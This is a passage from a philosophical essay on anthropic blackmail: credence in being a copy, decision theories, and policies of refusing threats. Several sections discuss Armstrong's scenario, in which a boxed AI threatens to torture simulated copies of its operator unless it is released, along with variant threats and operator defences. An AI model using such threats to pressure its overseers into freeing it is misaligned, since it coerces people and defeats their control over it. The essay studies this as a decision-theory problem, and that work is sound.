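Another objection is that indistinguishability is not transitive. A may look just like B, and B just like C, when A and C look different. Suppose Dr. Evil has duplicated a student named Dakota 999 times and put the thousand Dakotas in cells numbered from 0. The colours of the cells change gradually from green at cell 0 through blue at 250, red at 500 and yellow at 750, then back to green. Nobody can tell neighbouring cells apart. By the indifference principle, a Dakota in a bright green cell should be as confident of being in cell 0 as in cell 1, as confident of cell 1 as of cell 2, and so on up to cell 500. She would then have to think she is as likely to be in the red cell as in the green one, although she can see that her walls are green.

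Weatherson offers Elga two replies and considers both defensible. Elga could agree with the philosopher Delia Graff Fara that different colours are never truly indistinguishable. Or he could count two situations as similar only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same situations. Neighbouring cells would then fail the test, because some cell further along looks the same as one of them but not the other. A blackmailer who makes the copies' surroundings identical avoids the problem anyway.

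Weatherson's case of Morgan is harder to answer. Dr. Evil has made infinitely many duplicates of her and written a serial number on each one's left leg in invisible ink. If Morgan gives every number the same credence, that credence has to be zero, yet she is certain she has some number. This violates countable additivity, the axiom that if the possibilities in a countable list are incompatible, the probability that one of them is true equals the sum of their probabilities. The axiom has critics, among them the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, so Weatherson adds a second step.

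Dr. Evil has also made the Morgans immortal. He wipes their memories every fifty years and records the number of wipes on the right leg, again in invisible ink. Morgan wonders whether her left-leg number, L, is at least as large as her right-leg number, R. Suppose L is 57. Only 58 values of R, from 0 to 57, would make the answer yes, and infinitely many would make it no, so the probability of yes is zero. The same holds for any value of L. Now suppose R is 68. Only 68 values of L would make the answer no, and infinitely many would make it yes, so the probability of yes is one. The same holds for any value of R. Morgan therefore already knows that learning L would make her certain the answer is no, and that learning R would make her certain it is yes.

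To avoid a contradiction, Morgan has to give up a natural rule: if one of several possibilities must be true, and a claim would have the same probability whichever turned out to be true, then the claim should have that probability now. Weatherson finds this rule more plausible than the indifference principle. He thinks the argument is persuasive but admits he cannot make it conclusive.

The trouble can arise even if only finitely many duplicates ever exist. In another of Weatherson's cases, Dr. Evil tells Odysseus that he will roll a fair die and torture him if it lands on 6. Otherwise, he will let Odysseus go, make two duplicates of him as he is now, and tell them both the same story. He will then roll again, and either torture both duplicates or make two duplicates of each, and so on. Judging by the die, Odysseus has a 1/6 chance of torture. But whenever the process stops, Dr. Evil tortures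 more than half of all the Odysseuses who ever exist: one of one, two of three, four of seven, and so on. By the indifference principle, the chance of torture seems to be more than 1/2. Weatherson traces the conflict to the same natural rule that misled Morgan. The conflict arises merely because it is possible, though with probability zero, that the die never lands on 6 and the duplication goes on forever.

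Weatherson puts more weight on the difference between risk and uncertainty than on any of these objections. He takes the distinction from the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette player faces risk, because they do not know where the ball will land but have good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century is a matter of uncertainty, because nobody has a comparable reason to give it an exact probability. Weatherson thinks that a person's ignorance about which duplicate they are is also uncertainty. The indifference principle turns that ignorance into an exact probability, which then guides a decision about torture.

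Weatherson would represent the victim's beliefs with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. The victim's credence in being the duplicate is then a range, such as 0.2 to 0.8 or even 0 to 1. The victim still treats the two possibilities alike, because their credence in being the original has the same range.

Weatherson gives a similar answer to the Coma case. Al has no reason to raise or lower his credence in heads, but Weatherson denies that this is a reason to leave it unchanged. He compares Al to Jane, who knows that her neighbour Mack rolls a fair die to choose which of six horses to back. She knows nothing about the horses. When she hears a party next door, she realizes that Mack has won, so the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won. Her credence that the die landed on 2 was exactly 1/6, but it may now be as vague as her credence that horse 2 won. In the same way,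 Al's credence about the coin becomes as vague as his credence about who he is. If his credence that he is Al ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, the formula from Azhar and colleagues gives him a credence in heads ranging from about 1% to 50%.

### Later defences and a deeper doubt

Builes replies briefly to Weatherson in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*. Builes drops the appeal to how experiences feel and requires equal credence between two positions in the same possible world only when both are compatible with the person's evidence. An externalist can accept this principle, because it does not apply to Dr. Evil if his evidence includes the fact that he is on the moon. Builes would rather give up countable additivity than the principle, but also offers a version limited to finite numbers of people. This version covers Dr. Evil's case and even a million copies of Dave, but not an infinite multiverse.

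Builes objects to imprecise credences because it is unclear which range the victim should choose. Suppose two duplicates are in indistinguishable rooms. Neither seems to have a reason to give a range of 0.317 to 0.753 for being in the first room, for example, instead of 0.292 to 0.819. The least arbitrary range is 0 to 1. But on the usual interpretation, someone with that range is not strictly more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that they are in the first room, which seems wrong.

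Builes also gives a positive argument for equal credences. Suppose someone will soon torture one of two people who have the same evidence, and you think you are probably the safe one. The other person will think the same about themselves, and so will think you are probably the one in danger. It seems strange for two equally rational people with the same evidence to disagree in this way. If both have equal credences, they agree that each is equally likely to be tortured.

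The philosopher Emily Adlam replies in *Against Self-Location* that such a disagreement is a problem only if there is one correct credence. Adlam doubts that there is. A die roll is a physical process, and its symmetries are a reason to give each face the same probability. If the die turns out to be weighted, we change the probabilities. But no process puts "you" into either Dr. Evil or Dup. Both men exist, and there is no further physical fact about which one you are. So nothing could count as a reason for one division of credence over another, even an equal one.

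Adlam thinks Elga's proof goes wrong in moving from Coma to Toss-and-Duplication. In Coma, only one man wakes in each possible world, so he learns who he is by learning how the coin landed. Adlam accepts that in this case there is a single right credence in heads. In Toss-and-Duplication, two men are awake in the same possible world, and no fact about the coin settles which one Al is. Azhar and colleagues allow Elga this move but dispute the 10%.

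Bostrom and others have defended particular self-locating credences by appealing to bets. If there are 999 copies and one original, and they all bet that they are copies, 999 will win. Adlam asks why a selfish person should care about the total winnings. In an example based on David Albert's idea, researchers make five copies of a person, destroy the original body and keep the copies in comas for a year. They randomly assign the copies the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 and feed each one in proportion to its number, so that the copies wake with very different masses. Each copy then bets on its own number before it can tell how heavy it is. If the copies want to maximize their total winnings, they should all bet on 1, because two of them will win. But if they care about each copy in proportion to its mass, and the copy numbered 10 has more than twice the mass of a copy numbered 1, they should all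 bet on 10. Adlam concludes that, for practical purposes, these credences only reflect how much the bettors care about each copy, and that rationality doesn't determine how much they should care.

On this view, Dr. Evil could give no credence to being Dup and refuse without being irrational. But if he is Dup, the PDF will still torture him, and many victims would take little comfort in having made no mistake.

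In *Indifference*, a blog post about Elga's paper, Schwarz argues that Dr. Evil can refuse on different grounds. Schwarz asks why it should matter whether two indistinguishable people are in the same possible world, any more than whether they are in the same city. Elga's restriction also does not fully rule out scepticism, because a sceptic with enough money could win any argument by building brains in vats that match the opponent's experiences. Schwarz prefers a principle that requires equal credence only between possibilities that fit both a person's current evidence and their prior beliefs equally well. Dr. Evil was sure that he was on the moon, so he "should be unimpressed" by the message. However, Dr. Evil knows that Dup remembers being just as sure, which weakens this answer.

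*Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) supports Elga's principle using the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which researchers wake a woman once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. The paper reaches Elga's answer, a credence of 1/3 in heads, by a different route and treats the agreement as evidence that his reasoning is correct. However, it describes the principle's tendency to favour situations in which a person has many duplicates as somewhat unsettling. By contrast, *Against Many Worlds* (2026) concludes that there is probably no way to derive rationally compelling probabilities for self-location, including in arguments about simulations.

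The case for equal credence is therefore weaker than Elga claimed. Nobody has derived equal credence from premises that all sides accept. Still, if a victim must choose an exact number, no other number seems less arbitrary than one half.

### What happens to the threat if the credence is vague

Suppose there is one copy, and let *q* be the victim's credence that they are that copy. As before, *T* is the harm to a copy that refuses and *C* is the cost to the original of complying. The expected loss is *q* × *T* from refusing and (1 − *q*) × *C* from complying. Complying is therefore better when

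*q* > *C* / (*C* + *T*)

If *C* is a quarter of *T*, the threshold is 0.2. A victim who follows Elga has a credence of 0.5 and should comply. If a victim's credence ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, the range as a whole doesn't determine whether to comply, because the answer differs within it. With *C* = 1 and *T* = 4, a credence of 0.1 gives an expected loss of 0.4 from refusing and 0.9 from complying, so refusing is better. A credence of 0.9 gives 3.6 from refusing and 0.1 from complying, so complying is better.

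A narrower range of credences can still settle what the victim should do. If the victim's credence ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, all of it is above the threshold of 0.2, so the victim should comply. The blackmailer can also lower the threshold by threatening something worse.

| Harm threatened (*T*) | Threshold | Credence of exactly 0.5 | Range of 0.1 to 0.9 | Range of 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a tenth of *C* | 0.91 | refuse | refuse | no verdict |
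| half of *C* | 0.67 | refuse | no verdict | no verdict |
| 4 times *C* | 0.20 | comply | no verdict | no verdict |
| 10 times *C* | 0.09 | comply | comply | no verdict |

If the victim's probability of being the original ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, the threat has to be more than nine times as bad as complying before the victim clearly ought to give in. If it ranges from 0 to 1, no threat is bad enough, because the victim could be certain to be the original.

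Extra copies may not help the blackmailer either. With 1,000 copies, Weatherson's approach requires only that the victim treat all 1,001 people alike. The victim's credence of being the original can still go as high as 0.9, as long as the credence of being any particular copy can go just as high. The credence of being one of the copies then goes as low as 0.1, as it did with one copy, so a threshold of 0.2 again gives no verdict.

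A victim with no verdict must still choose whether to comply. One cautious rule is to choose the option with the smaller worst-case expected loss. With one copy and a credence range of 0.1 to 0.9, that loss is 0.9 × *T* for refusing and 0.9 × *C* for complying. Under this rule, the victim should comply whenever *T* is greater than *C*, just as they would with a credence of one half. A vague credence therefore doesn't protect a cautious victim against a threat with one copy.

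It does help against a threat with many copies. If there are 1,000 copies and the victim's credence of being one of them ranges from 0.1 to almost 1, the same rule favours complying only when *T* is more than about nine tenths of *C*. With equal credences, *T* would only have to be more than a thousandth of *C*. In the earlier example, surrender was as bad for Dr. Evil as 30 days of torture. A cautious Dr. Evil with this range of credences would refuse if the PDF threatened 1,000 copies with a week of torture.

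## Should the victim give in?

Whether a victim who accepts that they may be a copy should surrender depends on what they care about and how they compare their options. Dr. Evil cares only about the person he now is, and the earlier calculations took the PDF's threat as given. A victim with the same beliefs who cares about other things, or who asks what kind of victim it is best to be, may reach a different conclusion.

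### Three rules for choosing

Philosophers often compare rules for choosing using Newcomb's problem. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes an agent who sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A powerful predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

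Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent judges an act by what it causes. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more, so the agent takes both. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent judges an act by how well they should expect to do given that they perform it. People who take one box tend to find the million, so the agent takes one. Under updateless choice, the agent follows the policy that would have been best to adopt before the predictor made its prediction, which is again to take one box.

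Now suppose that a blackmailer has certainly made 1,000 copies of someone, that all 1,001 people will choose alike, and that the blackmailer punishes each copy for its own refusal. Refusing harms only the copies, who each lose *T* = 1, and complying harms only the original, who loses *C* = 500. Each cell of the table gives the expected loss from refusing and then from complying, rounded to one decimal place.

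| What the victim cares about | CDT | EDT | Updateless choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only themselves | 1.0 and 0.5: comply | 1.0 and 0.5: comply | depends on who counts as "themselves" |
| All 1,001 people equally | 1.0 and 0.5: comply | 1,000 and 500: comply | 1,000 and 500: comply |
| Only the original's goals | 0 and 0.5: refuse | 0 and 500: refuse | 0 and 500: refuse |

The selfish victim has a 1,000 in 1,001 chance of losing 1 by refusing and a 1 in 1,001 chance of losing 500 by complying. The others will make the same choice, but this doesn't affect the decision because the victim doesn't care what happens to them. A victim who cares about everyone faces the same comparison under CDT, where they count only the harm that their own act adds. Under EDT they count the harm from everyone's choice, which makes both expected losses 1,001 times as large and doesn't change which option is better.

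Dave, the operator in Armstrong's scenario, would belong in the bottom row if he only wanted to keep the AI confined. If he is a copy, he has no real AI to release, so his choice doesn't affect what he cares about. If he is the original, he loses 500 by complying. So he should refuse under all three rules, however many copies there are, even if he is nearly certain that he is one of them.

Updateless choice is harder to apply to a selfish victim. Before the PDF duplicates him, Dr. Evil regards any duplicate as another man. He would lose nothing under a policy of refusing but would have to give up his plans under a policy of complying, so he would commit to refusing. A planner with a copy-friendly view of identity would expect to continue as any of the 1,001 people. That planner's expected loss is 1.0 from refusing and 0.5 from complying, so they would commit to complying. Dup remembers making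 Dr. Evil's commitment to refuse, but he has reason to resent it because Dr. Evil cared nothing about him when he made it.

If the blackmailer will make the threat whatever the victim is like, the victim's values therefore matter more than the choice between these rules.

### When complying only brings good news

CDT and EDT recommend different actions when a choice is evidence of something it does not cause. One commenter on Armstrong's scenario devised a threat that relies on this difference. In this version, the AI has made no simulations yet. It says that if the person outside refuses to release it, it will create several million simulated people who face the same decision and torture all of them, whatever they answer.

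A selfish victim who follows EDT may comply even though complying cannot free a simulated person. If everyone in this position chooses alike, refusing means that the person outside has also refused, so the simulations exist and the victim is almost certainly one of them. Complying means that there are no simulations and the victim is outside. With *N* simulations, such a victim complies when *N*/(*N* + 1) × *T* is greater than *C*. For large *N* this is roughly when *T* is greater than *C*, so raising *N* from a hundred to millions barely changes the incentive to comply.

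A selfish victim who follows CDT refuses. If they are outside, the torture happens to other people, and if they are inside, they will be tortured whatever they choose.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss a similar weakness of EDT in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). In their XOR Blackmail case, a homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor finds out whether this is true and sends her a letter only if either the house is sound and she will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and she will not pay. If she follows EDT, she pays, because anyone who receives the letter and pays has a sound house. But paying doesn't get rid of termites, and her policy of paying means that she receives such letters when her house is sound and loses $1,000 each time.

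A selfish victim who gives in to the commenter's AI makes a similar mistake, since they give up *C* for the good news that they are the original. A victim who cares about the simulated people has a better reason to comply, because a refusal by the person outside would cause those people to be created and tortured.

### Copies that choose together

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, tries to find the right decision in such cases without first asking how likely the agent is to be one copy or another. His agents use only the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds, their own values, and the links between their decisions. Two agents' decisions are linked when some combinations of them are impossible. Identical copies in identical situations, for example, cannot decide differently, so each should choose as if choosing for both.

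For agents who are not identical, Armstrong requires the linking to be self-confirming, meaning that if both agents believe it, their decisions will make it true. For example, if two identical agents believe they will decide alike, they will act on this belief and do so. If they believe they will make opposite decisions, they will still decide alike, so that belief is not self-confirming. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any other agent who would do the same, and then maximizes expected utility on that assumption.

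Armstrong illustrates the theory with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty wakes once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon for £*x* that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On heads she buys one coupon and loses £*x*. On tails she buys two and gains £(1 − *x*) on each.

If Beauty adds up the gains and losses of all her awakenings, her expected gain is:

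1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x* = 1 − 3*x*/2

She should buy at any price below £2/3. If she instead averages over the awakenings in each world, her expected gain is:

1/2 × (1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x* = 1/2 − *x*

Beauty should now buy only below £1/2. Someone who reasons by SIA gives tails a credence of 2/3, and someone who reasons by SSA gives it 1/2, so we would expect them to buy below £2/3 and £1/2 respectively. Beauty reaches the same two prices from her values alone.

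SSA's trouble with reference classes also has a counterpart here, because an average depends on whom it includes, much as a credence under SSA depends on the reference class. Suppose Beauty averages over her awakenings and some number of other people who are not offered the coupon. Her highest price is 50p with no others and about 65p with ten, and it approaches £2/3 as the number grows.

Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept. He considers a variant with two possible women, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. If the coin lands heads, only one of them exists, each with equal chance. If it lands tails, both exist. If Beauty values only the woman physically continuous with her, a world containing only Snow White is worth nothing to her. Her expected gain at price *x* is 1/2 × (1 − *x*) − 1/4 × *x*, so she pays up to £2/3. If she values whichever psychologically identical woman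 exists on heads, she pays only up to £1/2.

The same method works for blackmail. In the earlier example, the blackmailer claims to have made 99 copies, and there is an even chance of a bluff. The original receives the message either way. If the victim adds up everyone's losses, the expected loss is 1/2 × 99 × *T*, or 49.5*T*, from refusing and *C* from complying. The victim should comply if *T* is more than about a fiftieth of *C*. If the victim averages over the people who exist, the expected loss is 1/2 × 99/100 × *T*, or 0.495*T*, from refusing and 1/2 × *C* + 1/2 × *C*/100, or 0.505*C*, from complying. The victim should then comply only if *T* is slightly greater than *C* or more. These thresholds are the same as those under SIA and SSA, respectively.

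A victim who cares about the copies avoids much of the difficulty over belief. Weatherson and Adlam deny that anything fixes the right credence in being a copy, but this victim doesn't need that credence to decide. The victim needs to know how probable it is that the copies exist, and whether a thousand people's suffering is a thousand times as bad as one person's.

Armstrong's results for selfish agents are less well supported than his others. He derives his other results mainly from a principle of consistency, under which an agent can commit a later self to a decision. The principle does not apply when the later self's preferences differ, as those of selfish copies do, because each copy wants the gain for itself. Armstrong therefore adds a principle that copies facing the same linked outcomes should decide in the same way. He admits that a causal decision theorist could object that this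 assumes something like EDT, and suggests treating it as a deal that all selfish agents would like to have in force. But a man in Dup's position may see no reason to keep his side of the deal.

### The case for a policy of refusal

So far we have assumed that the blackmailer makes the threat whatever the victim is like. But a blackmailer who can predict how victims will respond will choose them more carefully.

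In the Mechanical Blackmail, another case from *Functional Decision Theory*, a blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it herself. She is a perfect predictor and starts the program only if she expects the victim to pay. The victim then receives a letter saying that the program is running.

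A victim who follows CDT or EDT pays, since $1,000 is much less than $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she runs the program. Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), a form of updateless choice in which an agent asks what would happen if their decision procedure gave each possible answer. If the answer is to pay, the blackmailer runs the program and the victim loses $1,000, but if the answer is to refuse, the blackmailer almost certainly never runs it. A victim who follows FDT therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter.

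The predictor does not have to be perfect. Suppose she wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time. A policy of refusing then has an expected cost of $900, and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so refusing is still better. The two policies break even at an error rate of 0.1%. At 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 and the victim should pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares print this last rate as 0.011%, which must be a slip, because refusing would then cost only $110.)

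Yudkowsky had already answered Armstrong's boxed AI in this way. He said he always presses the reset button in such situations and so will never find himself in one. Wei Dai pointed out that the AI might have tortured the copies before anyone could reach the button. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that knew him well enough to simulate him would also know he would reset it, and so would have no reason to make the threat or carry it out. He thought the right rule was to ignore threats and respond to offers that benefit both sides, but admitted he did not know how to derive it.

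For a victim who counts the harm to every copy, the condition for refusing is easy to state. Let *p* now be the chance of being threatened given a policy of complying, and *q* the chance of being threatened despite a policy of refusing. A complier's expected loss is *p* × *C*, and a refuser's is *q* × *N* × *T*, so refusing is the better policy when

*q* × *N* × *T* < *p* × *C*

With 1,000 copies, *T* = 1, *C* = 500 and *p* = 1, this becomes *q* × 1,000 < 500, so *q* must be below 0.5. Once the threat has arrived, the victim loses 500 by complying and 1,000 by refusing. Refusing is still the better policy if it prevents more than half of the threats.

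More copies make the condition harder to meet. The last column of the table applies to a blackmailer who is equally good at recognizing refusers and compliers, and who threatens only people they expect to comply. If the blackmailer is right with probability *a*, then *p* = *a* and *q* = 1 − *a*, and refusing is better when *a* is greater than *N* × *T* / (*N* × *T* + *C*).

| Copies | Loss if everyone refuses | *q* must be below (if *p* = 1) | Accuracy above which refusing is better |
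|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 66.7% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 95.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 99.95% |

Refusal therefore works best against a blackmailer who predicts well. It also deters less when the copies take few resources to make and run. If the blackmailer values those resources at 1 and the victim's compliance at 100, a threat is worthwhile only when they think the chance of compliance is above 1%. If the copies take almost no resources, the blackmailer may threaten people who will almost certainly refuse, in the hope of finding an exception. Then *q* is close to *p*, and the condition for refusing reduces to *N* × *T* < *C*, as if the policy had no deterrent effect.

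The victim must also be able to show that they will refuse, and the blackmailer must be able to show that they will punish refusal. Wei Dai asked why a human or an AI would verify an opponent's commitment when it would be better off if the opponent could not commit. Someone answered that the AI might already have committed to carrying out the threat against anyone who refused to inspect its code. Wei Dai said that he would inspect the code if he believed this, but asked how he could come to believe it without first inspecting the code.

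It is unclear whether the blackmailer or the victim has the advantage. A blackmailer may commit first to punishing everyone who refuses, including those who could never have been persuaded. A policy of refusal then no longer deters the blackmailer, and a victim who keeps to it is punished. But a victim may also have committed first to refusing all blackmailers, including this kind. Whether this race to commit first has a stable outcome is a separate problem.

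### Refusing when the threat has already arrived

Many philosophers accept that it can be good to be disposed to refuse threats but deny that refusing is rational once the blackmailer has made the threat. Parfit (2001) argues this in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* against David Gauthier, who held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is in the agent's interests.

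Parfit imagines living on a desert island with someone who has a bomb and always carries out threats. The two can read each other's intentions. To avoid being enslaved, Parfit makes himself disposed to always ignore threats. The other islander then has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational for Parfit to ignore this threat and die, because he had good reason to become disposed to ignore threats.

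Gauthier later required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made their life go better. This seems to let Parfit hand over the coconut. But Parfit adds to the example that becoming a threat-ignorer saved his life some time ago. Acquiring the disposition has then made his life go better, so Gauthier's revised view again requires him to keep the coconut and be blown up. Parfit suggests that Gauthier could instead require the disposition to be in one's interests at the time of acting, but a disposition to ignore threats fails this test when a fatal threat arrives.

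Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* makes the same complaint about FDT. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and are certain you will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. Refusers rarely face blackmail, but Schwarz considers this irrelevant because you are already facing it and avoiding it "isn't on the table". Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement right from neutral premises.

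Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the claim that agents who follow FDT end up with more utility. Schwarz replies that this depends on which situations we compare. Among people who have already been threatened, those who pay do better. Over a whole lifetime, refusers may do better because they receive fewer threats, but they might still do worse if someone set out to punish people for using FDT.

Schwarz also points out that pride can deter blackmail without any change of decision theory. A proud person who follows CDT may prefer ruin to giving in, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave them alone. In the calculation above, pride makes complying worse for the victim, which raises *C*. Pride works well against ordinary blackmail but less well against threats to many copies. With *T* = 1 and a million copies, a victim who counts everyone's suffering would have to regard giving in as worse than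 a million units of harm.

William MacAskill's Bomb case, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, is a harder case for the refuser. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb in the left box only because a simulation of you chose the right box. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note explaining her prediction, and you will never meet another agent.

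Under FDT, you take the left box and burn. Judged in advance, a policy of taking it saves you $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases, so it is better unless avoiding that death is worth more than 10²⁶ dollars to you. MacAskill rejects this result by appeal to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires you to choose the best option when you are certain what each will bring. The principle is very plausible, but it does not apply directly to a selfish victim of indexical blackmail, who is uncertain who they are and therefore what refusing will bring. However, a victim who cares about all 1,001 people, and knows that they will all choose alike, is certain that refusing means a loss of 1,000 and complying a loss of 500. If the victim may treat the linked choice as one option, Guaranteed Payoffs requires them to comply.

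These objections assume that the victim cannot control the threat once it has arrived. That may be false if the blackmailer predicts people's behavior by simulating them, because the victim might be inside the simulation, with the blackmailer still waiting to see what they will do.

Cooper and colleagues study this possibility for agents who follow CDT. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent thinks they are equally likely to be the real agent or the predictor's simulation. Taking one box causes the predictor to put the $1,000,000 in the box if they are the simulation, and loses them $1,000 if they are real. Taking one box is better in expectation by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500, so even a causal decision theorist should do it.

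The same reasoning gives two stable answers in the Mechanical Blackmail. This assumes that the blackmailer simulates the victim once, and that the victim cares about the real person's money even if they are the simulation. A victim who expects to pay should think it equally likely that they are the simulation or the real person, since both will see the letter. Refusing would have an expected cost of $500,000 and paying would cost $1,000, so they pay. A victim who expects to refuse knows that they must be the simulation, since only the simulation will see a letter. Paying would cause the blackmailer to run the program against the real person, who will refuse and lose $1,000,000. So the victim refuses, and the real person loses nothing.

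Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the policy that is best in advance is always one that an agent could follow under CDT with suitable beliefs of this kind, though it may not be the only one, as the blackmail example shows. Their methods also require the predictor's behaviour to change continuously with the agent's probability of choosing each act. A blackmailer who threatens everyone whose chance of complying is above some cutoff, and nobody else, does not meet this requirement.

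A victim who may be a copy therefore has a reason to comply if the copy was made for punishment, but a reason to refuse if it was made for prediction. If one copy serves both purposes, a selfish victim has reason to comply and avoid the punishment, while a victim who cares only about the original's goals should refuse.

### Threats, offers and mistakes

To follow a policy of refusing threats, a victim must be able to recognize them. In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, Armstrong describes extortion as a departure from a default outcome in which the extorter makes no threat. The victim's surrender must be the best outcome for the extorter and worse than the default for the victim. Carrying out the threat must be worse for the extorter than either dropping it or never having made it. More broadly, Armstrong argues that extortion is hard to distinguish from trade.

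Suppose an AI has created a billion beings and is torturing them, and offers to stop in return for something. If it began the torture to gain bargaining power, a refuser should turn the offer down. If it began because it enjoys torture, the victims would have suffered anyway, and accepting the offer leaves both sides better off. In the formula, a reputation for refusing doesn't reduce the chance of the second kind of torture, so *p* and *q* are equal, and the deal is worth taking whenever *N* × *T* is greater than *C*.

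An AI that threatens torture only to win concessions may look exactly the same from outside as one that would torture anyway because it enjoys it. The second AI might also have made itself enjoy torture long ago to improve its position in later negotiations. A victim who refuses to give in to threats would then have to treat the enjoyment as part of the threat, and it is unclear how far back in the AI's history the victim should look.

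The default is also open to dispute. Robert Nozick distinguished a baseline of what would normally happen from a baseline of what morality requires. If someone normally tortures captives and proposes to stop for a fee, the proposal is an offer by the first baseline and a threat by the second. Wei Dai suggested comparing each outcome with one in which both sides go about their own business without trying to influence each other. Another participant saw no reason in decision theory to give inaction this special status. An agent that could make 1,000 paperclips for a partner but offers 100 might equally be threatening to withhold the other 900.

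A more practical test is whether it hurts or helps you when others expect you to give them what they want. It helps you when a shopkeeper expects you to pay for bread, because he stocks more of it, but it hurts you when a blackmailer expects you to give in, because he makes copies of you. The test fits the case for refusal well because it directly checks whether a reputation for giving in brings more threats. But the victim must judge how others would have behaved if they had expected something else, and may have little evidence about that from a single message.

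Mistakes can hurt a refuser even when the policy is sound. With 1,000 copies, *T* = 1 and *C* = 500, suppose that blackmailers wrongly expect a refuser to comply one time in ten. The refuser's expected loss is 100, compared with 500 for someone who always complies and always receives threats. But when the mistake happens, 1,000 copies suffer, and complying would have halved the loss. A refuser may also mistake an offer for a threat. If the AI was already torturing the copies for its own enjoyment, rejecting its offer to stop in exchange for 500 allows 1,000 units of suffering that the refuser could have prevented.

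One commenter on Armstrong's scenario wondered whether a refuser should keep a 1 in 10,000 chance of reasoning in the ordinary way, as an escape from such traps. That chance would be too small to tempt a blackmailer who needs a 1% chance of compliance to break even, but it would also rescue only one in 10,000 of the refusers threatened by mistake.

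## The race to make more copies

### Dr. Evil's defence

The more copies the PDF makes, the better its threat works, so Dr. Evil could protect himself by making copies of his own. Elga imagines him installing hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation before the message arrives. Each brain is always in the same subjective state as Dr. Evil, and he has arranged to torture any brain that surrenders. When he reads the message, he should be confident that he is one of these brains, which gives him a selfish reason to refuse. The PDF could have prevented this by making thousands of brains and threatening to torture any that refused. Dr. Evil could then have made millions. Stephanie Lewis called this kind of contest a "brain race", and Elga is uncomfortable that the fate of the Earth might depend on one.

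An anonymous referee objected that Dr. Evil believes in the vats only because he remembers installing them. The referee argued that if he trusts that memory, he should also trust that he installed them himself and so is not in a vat. Elga replies that Dr. Evil can trust this memory, like his others, without being sure that he is Dr. Evil. A brain in one of the vats has the same memory and is right to conclude that the vats exist.

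The defence works only if everyone is still indistinguishable at the moment of choice, so Dr. Evil has to relay the PDF's message to every vat as he reads it. The PDF has a similar problem. If it made Dup from a scan of Dr. Evil that was older than the vats, Dup would not remember them, and anyone who did would know that he was not Dup and could safely refuse.

Let *B* be the number of protective copies, which suffer *T* if they surrender. As before, the blackmailer's *N* copies suffer *T* if they refuse, and the original loses *C* by complying. With equal credence over all *N* + *B* + 1 people, the expected losses for a selfish victim are:

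refusing: *N* × *T* / (*N* + *B* + 1)

complying: (*B* × *T* + *C*) / (*N* + *B* + 1)

Complying is therefore better when

(*N* − *B*) × *T* > *C*

With no protective copies, this is the same as the earlier condition. With protective copies, the blackmailer needs a lead of more than *C*/*T* copies, regardless of the total number. In the running example, surrender is as bad for Dr. Evil as 30 days of torture and the threat is a week of torture, so the PDF needs a lead of five. The table shows what happens if the PDF has 1,000 copies.

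| Protective copies | Expected loss from refusing | Expected loss from complying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.99 days | 43 minutes | surrender |
| 500 | 4.66 days | 2.35 days | surrender |
| 996 | 3.505 days | 3.506 days | refuse |
| 2,000 | 2.33 days | 4.68 days | refuse |

With 996 protective copies, Dr. Evil refuses because refusing lowers his expected loss by about a minute and a half. He is almost certain that he is a brain in a vat, and has roughly even odds of torture whatever he does. Since everyone in his state of mind will also refuse, the PDF tortures 1,000 people for a week. If they had all surrendered, 996 would have been tortured under Dr. Evil's arrangement. The two sets of copies nearly cancel out in his decision, but each round of the race increases the number of people who will suffer.

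If Dr. Evil cared only about whether the bomb went off, he would refuse anyway, so neither side would have a reason to start the race.

### Defensive simulations

One commenter on Armstrong's scenario proposed a defence that uses rewards. The AI is confined to a box about a metre across, so it can run only a limited number of copies of Dave. Dave commits that if he ever creates a superintelligent AI that does what he asks, he will have it spread through the reachable universe and use a good part of a galaxy's resources to simulate him in this exact situation. Every simulation that refuses to release the boxed AI will get a surprise party and then a blissful life. The commenter called these "defensive simulations".

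If each of *B* defensive simulations gains *R* by refusing, complying is better when

*N* × *T* − *B* × *R* > *C*

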